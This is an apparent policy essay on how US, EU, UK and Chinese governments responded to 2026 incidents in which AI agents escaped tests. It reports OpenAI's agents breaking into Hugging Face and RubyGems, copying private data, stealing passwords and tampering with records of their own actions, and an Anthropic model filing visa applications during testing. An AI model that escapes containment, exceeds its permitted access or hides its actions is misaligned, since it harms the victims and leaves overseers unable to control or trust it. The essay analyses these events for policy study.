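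Another reporting category comes closer to applying. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents had tampered with records of what they did. But the deception must also show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased, and OpenAI could have argued that the risk had not. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident, the state's emergency office would have kept the report confidential, so SB 53 gave Hugging Face no right to learn who had attacked it.

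New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

The hypothetical outbreak on television boxes would probably fall outside SB 53 too, since petty fraud would not kill anyone and would take a long time to cost $1 billion. The law also puts the duty on the developer, who might not know that somebody had altered its open weights and released the agents. California can still decide much of how the law works in practice, and Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to matter well beyond the state in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report.

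### What Washington was already doing

The American debate had changed before any of the break-ins became public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and people saw how good it was at hacking. For months before that, Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and focused on overriding state safety laws.

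On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It asks developers to help the government decide which models are powerful enough to need attention, and to give officials and selected partners access to them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly bars its use to create mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

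In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

### The bills of late July

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner announced a package of bills on data centres, safety tests before release, consumer AI agents and help for displaced workers. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, noted that this came days after the OpenAI model's escape. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the same day as the Kill Switch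 proposal, with four more sponsors from both parties. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

These dates make Congress look faster than it was. The FRONTIER Act was the oversight part of the June draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* dates to seven weeks earlier. That is quick for Congress, but the draft predated the main attack on Hugging Face by about a month. Warner is also unlikely to have written several bills in the hours after OpenAI's announcement. The Kill Switch Act is the most likely to have been a response, although its sponsors may have had a text ready, since two days is very little time to write one.

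This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts. The break-in gave members of Congress a reason to push bills they or their colleagues had been working on, and it probably drew more attention to those bills. There is little sign that it changed the content of the July bills.

A kill switch is also better suited to July's incident than to an outbreak, because nobody has one that can shut down copies of an AI running on hijacked TV boxes.

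### The Senate talks in September

The strongest pressure for a law came in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Senators had also been writing letters, and Lisa Blunt Rochester had asked for federal testing standards after the Meta break-in.

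A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to pass stricter laws of their own.

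But the talks between Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, stalled that month, and opponents blocked a bill from Warner. Congress held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, but by then the president had announced a much gentler remedy.

News reports credited a researcher's resignation with driving the Senate talks, so it is unclear how much the break-ins contributed. The timing fits the resignation better. The Hugging Face break-in had been public for seven weeks without producing a Senate deal, and Rubio-Licht (2026) wrote on 15 September, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that the "chaos of the past week" had revived the argument about safety.

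But that week also brought new incidents, and on 11 September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had been behind the RubyGems attack. The coalition's letter cites both the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act. Senators who expected on 10 September to have a bill within a week must have started talking earlier. The break-ins probably made the resignation matter more than it would have a year before, because an insider's warning is easier to believe when the industry's models have just hacked several companies. I doubt anyone could measure the two effects separately.

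### A constitution without penalties

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Microsoft and Amazon had not. The signatories' main promises, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, were to have independent auditors check whether their systems worked as intended and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways".

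The second promise clearly came from the break-ins, but the first could have been made without them, since the FRONTIER Act had already proposed independent audits in July. Rubio-Licht adds that, before September's alarm, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before release, an idea from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". It set no penalties and, at first, no dates. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

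Trump had other reasons to want an agreement that autumn. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and opposition to data centres had become a problem for Republican candidates. At the same event he repeated his support for building data centres quickly and promised that the companies would contribute heavily to the places where they built. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The industry also had good access to the president. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The accord suited the companies because it let them choose their own auditors, but none of this shows that the donations produced it.

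### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump had said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. He had just told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", hence the name. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The director, Jay Clayton, is its chair. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

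On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The next day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the SI Force was requiring AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the damage. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the task force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

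Semafor called the demand the task force's first "action", in quotation marks (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It is unclear what gives the SI Force the power to make it. A president can organise officials into a task force without asking Congress, but new legal duties for private companies have to come from a statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report safety tests, and Trump revoked that order when he returned to office. Unless the SI Force can point to a statute of its own, its reporting rule is a strong request, though AI companies would be unwise to antagonise its members, some of whom, including the FTC's chairman, have legal powers in their regular jobs.

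This was nevertheless the fastest federal response to any of the incidents, and it followed one of the least harmful. The State Department processed none of the applications and the model compromised none of its systems, whereas agents at Hugging Face had copied private data and stolen passwords. The government probably reacted faster because the visa applications were addressed to it and it had a new task force looking for cases. A government might therefore react faster to rogue agents that bother a ministry than to agents that steal from thousands of households.

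### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and keeping control of models. The task force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

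On 3 December the White House published dates for the promises in September's accord. Each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

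These dates make it easier than it was in September to see whether a company has kept its word. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before an auditor has looked at any of its models.

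Good auditors may also struggle, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An audit is most useful if the auditor can choose what to examine and publish what it finds, but the deadlines don't determine whether auditors can do either.

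### The FTC and the courts

The government relied on older laws for the steps that were binding on AI companies. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun in the summer. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new law to demand documents, much as TSA did not need one to give orders to pipeline companies after the Colonial shutdown. But TSA could tell those companies which protections to install, while the FTC would first have to show that an AI company had treated consumers unfairly or misled them.

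The FTC could use the ban on deception to hold companies to some of their promises under the voluntary accord. It has often taken action against companies that broke their published privacy promises. If an AI company falsely announced that an outside auditor was checking its models, the FTC could try the same argument. But the agency would have to be willing to embarrass a company that had signed an agreement with the president, and the FTC's chairman helps run the task force that oversees the agreement.

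A suit against OpenAI is testing California's computer-access law, under which victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. The law applies to people who knowingly get into a computer without permission. The word "knowingly" causes the same difficulty as the intent requirement in the Morris case. OpenAI's agents got into other people's computers, but the company had meant them to stay offline and did not know for days what they had done. The court may have to decide whether a company can knowingly do something through an agent that acts against the company's plans. If the court decides that it can't, victims would be left with ordinary claims such as negligence, at least until a legislature changed the law.

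### Three stronger bills

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November and will take control of Congress in January. On 16 October, Politico had published a competing draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous models harder to block. Hashim thought the policy window was wide open and feared that passing a weak law would close it. Kingdon's theory allows for this, since the same event helps people with weak proposals as well as those with strong ones.

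The bills that followed were much tougher. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and about two weeks later they released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the same week, and Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

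| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government staff placed inside AI companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Safety rules | Models must meet government standards | No release without government approval | No binding federal standards |
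| Limits on the pace of development | Regulator could set them | None described | None described |

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which until now has tested models by agreement with their developers, limit how quickly a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. That rule would have given Hugging Face a much simpler claim against OpenAI than anyone has under California's computer-access law.

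The draft might not have prevented the attack. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the regulator would also need rules for how companies run tests. None of the three bills would do much about copies of an open-weight model already running on stolen computers, because an order to halt development would not stop those copies.

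The tougher provisions have made political support harder to keep. In July the FRONTIER Act had a Republican as one of its two main sponsors and would mostly have required audits and reports. The December version would let the government block models, and Obernolte had not put his name to it, though he was still talking to Trahan. The three bills also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. As recently as July, Bullock's main complaint about the best available draft was that it would override those laws.

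This change is the best evidence that events after June affected what politicians would propose as well as when. The break-ins are the most likely cause, though not the only one. Models had become more capable in the meantime, whistleblowers had spoken out, and voters had elected a different Congress.

### Where Downs's cycle would put December

Downs's cycle fits the first part of this story quite well. Until the spring of 2026, it was mostly specialists who worried. Alarm rose over the summer and peaked in September, when the president offered an easy solution. He called the accord "a form of protection", with the confidence Downs expected at that stage. In the next stage, people would learn what they had to give up for real protection, but that had hardly begun by December. People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving up a product or a job, and no bill that would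 require anyone to make a sacrifice had come to a vote.

Attention had not collapsed by December either, and the bills were getting stronger. This may be partly because the incidents, though each fairly small, came out slowly, from OpenAI's admission in July to the visa applications in October, and kept the subject in the news for almost three months. So far they have had a cumulative effect, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, rather than boring people, as Downs would. But the disclosures will slow if companies now contain their tests properly, and five months is early to decide between the theories.

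The discussion was also moving to other subjects. In the first week of December, the most dramatic hearings on AI were about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, and intelligence officials were urging everyone to replace old encryption. Both issues keep AI on the agenda but give members of Congress little reason to think about agents that escape from tests.

Time is now the larger problem for the bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. In the new Congress, most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Even if the SAFE AI draft became law, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development.

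The two-year test for the Hugging Face break-in falls on 21 July 2028, counting from OpenAI's admission. For the draft's main requirements to be in force by then, the bill would have to become law by 21 January 2027, less than three weeks after the new Congress meets. The emergency powers and a lasting change in how companies test their models could both come much later and still count. Otherwise, only old laws and the auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December may be left to meet the test.

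## Cooperation and blame between countries, from Chernobyl to the AI break-ins

An American law could not make anyone in Frankfurt or São Paulo switch off a server. If rogue AI agents spread to dozens of countries, governments would have to warn one another and work together, but they might instead argue about whose fault it was. Three nuclear accidents are a useful comparison because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with all three, yet their international results were very different.

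An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares nuclear accidents with ozone depletion and COVID-19. It argues that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement if a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align and somebody has a solution ready.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The American nuclear regulator changed its rules on training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets companies see how they compare. Several countries sent observers or reviewed their own procedures, and in 1982 the IAEA began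 offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them. No treaty followed, because no other country had been harmed and the United States could fix its failures alone.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet officials gave a full account only in late August. Governments still agreed on two conventions within five months of the explosion. One requires countries to give early warning of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other makes it easier for countries to help each other when an accident happens.

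The Option Space credits the IAEA with much of this speed. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff could analyse a reactor accident and draft a treaty. During the Cold War, neither side would have readily trusted a conference that the other had called. But the two conventions mainly dealt with secrecy and emergency help, and governments did not adopt a treaty on nuclear plant safety until 1994.

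In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed stricter binding rules for reactors, but in 2015 the members of the 1994 treaty settled for a declaration instead.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
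|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, once Moscow admitted it | Yes |
| Harm across borders | None | Severe | Slight |
| Political alignment | Little demand for a treaty | Strong, for warnings and assistance | Divided over binding rules |
| Solution ready | Yes, for national regulators | Yes, the IAEA could draft it | Yes, but disputed |
| Result | American reforms, no treaty | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

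### How much the five conditions explain

The IAEA existed before all three accidents, and investigators established the cause of each. These two conditions may have been necessary for the Chernobyl conventions, but they cannot explain why the other accidents produced no treaty. Harm across borders fits the results best. But Fukushima may instead have produced no treaty because the Chernobyl conventions already covered warnings and assistance, which were easier to agree on than the issues that remained.

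Political alignment is as difficult to test as the political mood in Kingdon's theory, because people can always infer it afterwards from the result.

COVID-19 shows that severe harm across borders is not enough to produce a strong agreement. It hurt almost every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, yet the resulting pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States. The Option Space argues that the dispute over the virus's origin made cooperation harder. But governments agreed on the treaty without settling that dispute, so a clear cause seems helpful rather than essential.

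The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best precedent for people who hope to restrict AI development. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1985 researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals. By then the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models, so they would have much more to lose from a limit.

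All these cases are well known and well documented, and they were chosen for the essay partly because their results differed. With so few cases and five overlapping conditions, it would be easy to find a pattern that did not hold elsewhere. The essay calls the conditions "a rough map of what might matter". I would use them to look for what is missing before an AI outbreak, but not to calculate the chance of a treaty.

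### Europe's existing law

The European Union could respond to the AI break-ins under its existing AI Act, which required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the main attack on Hugging Face ended.

By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

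*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the agents had escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed that interpretation in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

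If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market. The process is also slow. The questions became public almost three months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. That may be quick enough to punish a developer, but it would have given agents that were still spreading plenty of time to move.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

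On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Under the plan, governments would agree that people must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. It would also aim to keep AI away from criminals and direct it towards uses such as medicine.

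The connection with the summer's break-ins is indirect. Burnham's main concern in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is AI that could improve itself without human direction. The announcement also mentions a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, in which the attacker may have used AI tools. It does not mention Hugging Face. Still, quick incident reporting would address one of the main problems the break-ins exposed.

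Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is risky because the agreement needs the consent of foreign governments, while a British law needs only Parliament's approval. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The British government is offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

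### China's plans

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

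The break-ins may have made Chinese officials more worried, but they did not create the policy. In April 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, President Xi Jinping asked for early warnings and an emergency response system for AI. That September, a Chinese government framework added preventing loss of control to its principles. The framework isn't binding, and Chinese rules have so far dealt mostly with content and ordinary security. A new law could change that, but there is only a promise to speed up legislation.

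### A line between Washington and Beijing

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety in May 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so the break-ins cannot have prompted the talks. By September, the two governments were discussing incidents in particular. American officials suggested that the two countries monitor AI-directed cyberattacks together and ask their AI companies to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

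Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that Friday, the White House announced regular talks and a communication channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence. China confirmed the channel the next day but used the term "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

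Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss the channel and ways of testing models at a meeting in Shenzhen in November (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two days before Trump and Xi met there, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

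At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to involve humans in any major military action. In the same interview, he said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. Neither that report nor Xinhua's mentions the incident channel.

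A modest line of communication can still lead to broader agreements. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

### Agents on servers in thirty countries

Suppose rogue AI agents are running on 20,000 rented or hijacked servers in thirty countries. They use a Chinese company's open-weight model that someone has altered, and they have stolen money in almost all of those countries.

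Of the five conditions, only harm across borders would clearly hold in December 2026. The cause would be uncertain. Washington and Beijing have agreed in principle to warn each other, but Trump opposes global rules. Governments have a partial solution, since they could copy the early-warning convention adopted after Chernobyl. They have less to put in a treaty on controlling AI, because current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to the AI Security Institute, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

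The lack of a suitable institution may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The G20 has the right members but no technical staff to investigate an outbreak, and Britain's institute, which has the staff, belongs to one government. Governments could create a new body, but even the Mine Ban Treaty, which they negotiated unusually fast, took 14 months. Somani and colleagues found that governments did not even share a definition of losing control of AI. An agreement to report outbreaks therefore seems much more likely than one that limits AI development.

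Some companies would have to report the outbreak to regulators. Zhang and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code for AI developers sets a deadline of two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code and California's law both rely on the developer to report, and the developer might not know about the altered copies. A planned British law would cover data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, so a hosting company could report the outbreak instead. None of these rules would stop a government from keeping quiet, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl in 1986.

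Nobody could order a shutdown in all thirty countries. Each government could tell companies on its own territory to disconnect servers, and Washington could press American cloud companies with data centres abroad. Beyond that, governments would have to ask each other for help. The campaign against Conficker is encouraging because volunteers won help from most of the world without a treaty.

One uncooperative country could undo much of the work. If it hosted 2 percent of the agents, they would still be on 400 servers after every other country had cleared its own. If they doubled every four days, as in the television-box example, they would be back on 20,000 servers in just over three weeks. Another government could break into the last 400 and delete the agents, but the host country might well treat that as an attack.

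### How governments might blame one another

An American official could blame China for this outbreak, correctly pointing out that a Chinese company published the model. A Chinese official could reply, also correctly, that somebody else had altered it and that many of the servers were in the United States.

Other governments might suspect that an accidental outbreak was a deliberate attack in disguise, like NotPetya. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, twelve days after the main attack began. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have traced the intruders to an American company and spent several days wondering whether the US government had sent them.

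The incident channel could reduce this suspicion, but only if both sides used it reliably. Suppose American officials think a break-in by Chinese AI agents is 80 percent likely to be an accident and 20 percent likely to be an attack. They expect China to report three-quarters of accidents promptly and to report a quarter of attacks as accidents. If China sends a warning, the chance of an attack falls to about 8 percent. If it sends nothing, the chance rises to 43 percent. A developer that took twelve days to recognise its own agents could therefore make its government look guilty by not knowing what to report.

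A large outbreak would at least give many countries their own captured machines to examine, so investigators in Brazil, Germany and China would not have to rely on an American company's account, as everyone did in July. But even if they all agreed on what the agents were doing, that would not rule out that a government had released them.

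## Whether an outbreak would bring restraint or an AI buildup

Governments frightened by rogue AI agents might slow the development of stronger AI, or decide that they need it as quickly as possible. A 2025 RAND exercise gives some idea of what a president's advisers might recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which players responded to a cyberattack of unknown origin and then learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried it out.

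### Advising a president about rogue agents

Each run took two hours. The players acted as senior officials on the National Security Council, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players in the fourth group were all officials, while the third group had only one.

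In the scenario, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Every group of players argued about whether China was responsible. If it was, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a coalition against them. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while working with it, so they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

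The second part was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories, for no known reason. All four groups now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a way to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

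Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, none of which would limit AI development. In every group, some players thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan for developing it quickly even during a cyberattack. A real government might likewise cooperate with China against the agents while speeding up AI work at home.

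This is weak evidence about what a president would do. The players did not have to face Congress, voters or AI companies, and they learned the cause after a week, much sooner than the public did with WannaCry. They were also handling an emergency, so they had little reason to discuss next year's AI models. Smith and colleagues use such games to find out which questions matter in a crisis, and four runs cannot show how likely any decision is. An attack that kills 26 people is also very different from petty fraud by agents on television boxes.

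### Why a bigger disaster might not slow a race

A rogue AI outbreak might frighten everyone without stopping the race to build advanced AI. Tan (2026) argues this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a mathematical model first published in December 2025. In the model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it gets nearly all the benefit, but if the AI escapes human control, both suffer the same disaster.

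Tan writes the payoffs to the leader (L) and the follower (F) as:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is the loss each side would suffer in a disaster, and I is the leader's investment. S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

Each side wants to lead if L is greater than F. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain overall only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), and this threshold rises with D. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because each side would deploy an AI there even though it expects to end up worse off.

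Suppose the AI is worth $25 billion, costs $10 billion to build, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the side that comes second gets nothing. A warning shot then raises both sides' estimates of what a disaster would cost each of them from $100 billion to $300 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −10 | −50 |
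| Follower's expected payoff | −20 | −60 |
| Advantage of leading | 10 | 10 |
| Value at which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value at which the leader breaks even | 37.5 | 87.5 |

Both sides now expect to lose much more, but leading is still $10 billion better than following.

The warning can speed up the race if each side thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose each believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. The advantage of leading over following then rises from $20 billion before the warning to $40 billion after it. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. By this logic, the people most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to hurry, and Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this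 way.

### What could make a warning work

The cost of disaster cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, but the probability of safety still affects it. A rogue AI outbreak would probably teach developers more about that probability, since it would show that their controls had failed. If both sides in the example lowered their estimate from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which leading beats following would double to $25 billion, exactly what the AI is worth. With any lower estimate, each side would rather let the other go first. So even in Tan's model, a warning shot can slow the race if it changes beliefs about safety as well as damage.

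Another assumption in the model is that if one side waits, the other will deploy. But both might hold back, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Before the warning, leading costs $10 billion on average and waiting costs $20 billion if the rival deploys, so waiting is better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. After the warning, leading costs $50 billion and waiting costs $60 billion if the rival deploys, so the rival need only be more than about 17 percent likely to hold back. A greater fear of disaster then makes restraint easier, because each side needs less trust in the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust, in which cooperation would be the better choice for both countries.

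A RAND paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a probability x, below one half, of getting AGI first. Mutual restraint is stable if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B).

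If being first is worth $80 billion more than being second, and a country that holds back alone still wins a quarter of the time, mutual restraint is stable only when both countries put the shared cost above $20 billion. A warning that raised their estimates from $10 billion to $30 billion would therefore make restraint stable. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, so the countries would have to change course together and be able to check on each other. Abraham and colleagues also mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls AI development and makes being first less valuable, a possibility their model leaves out.

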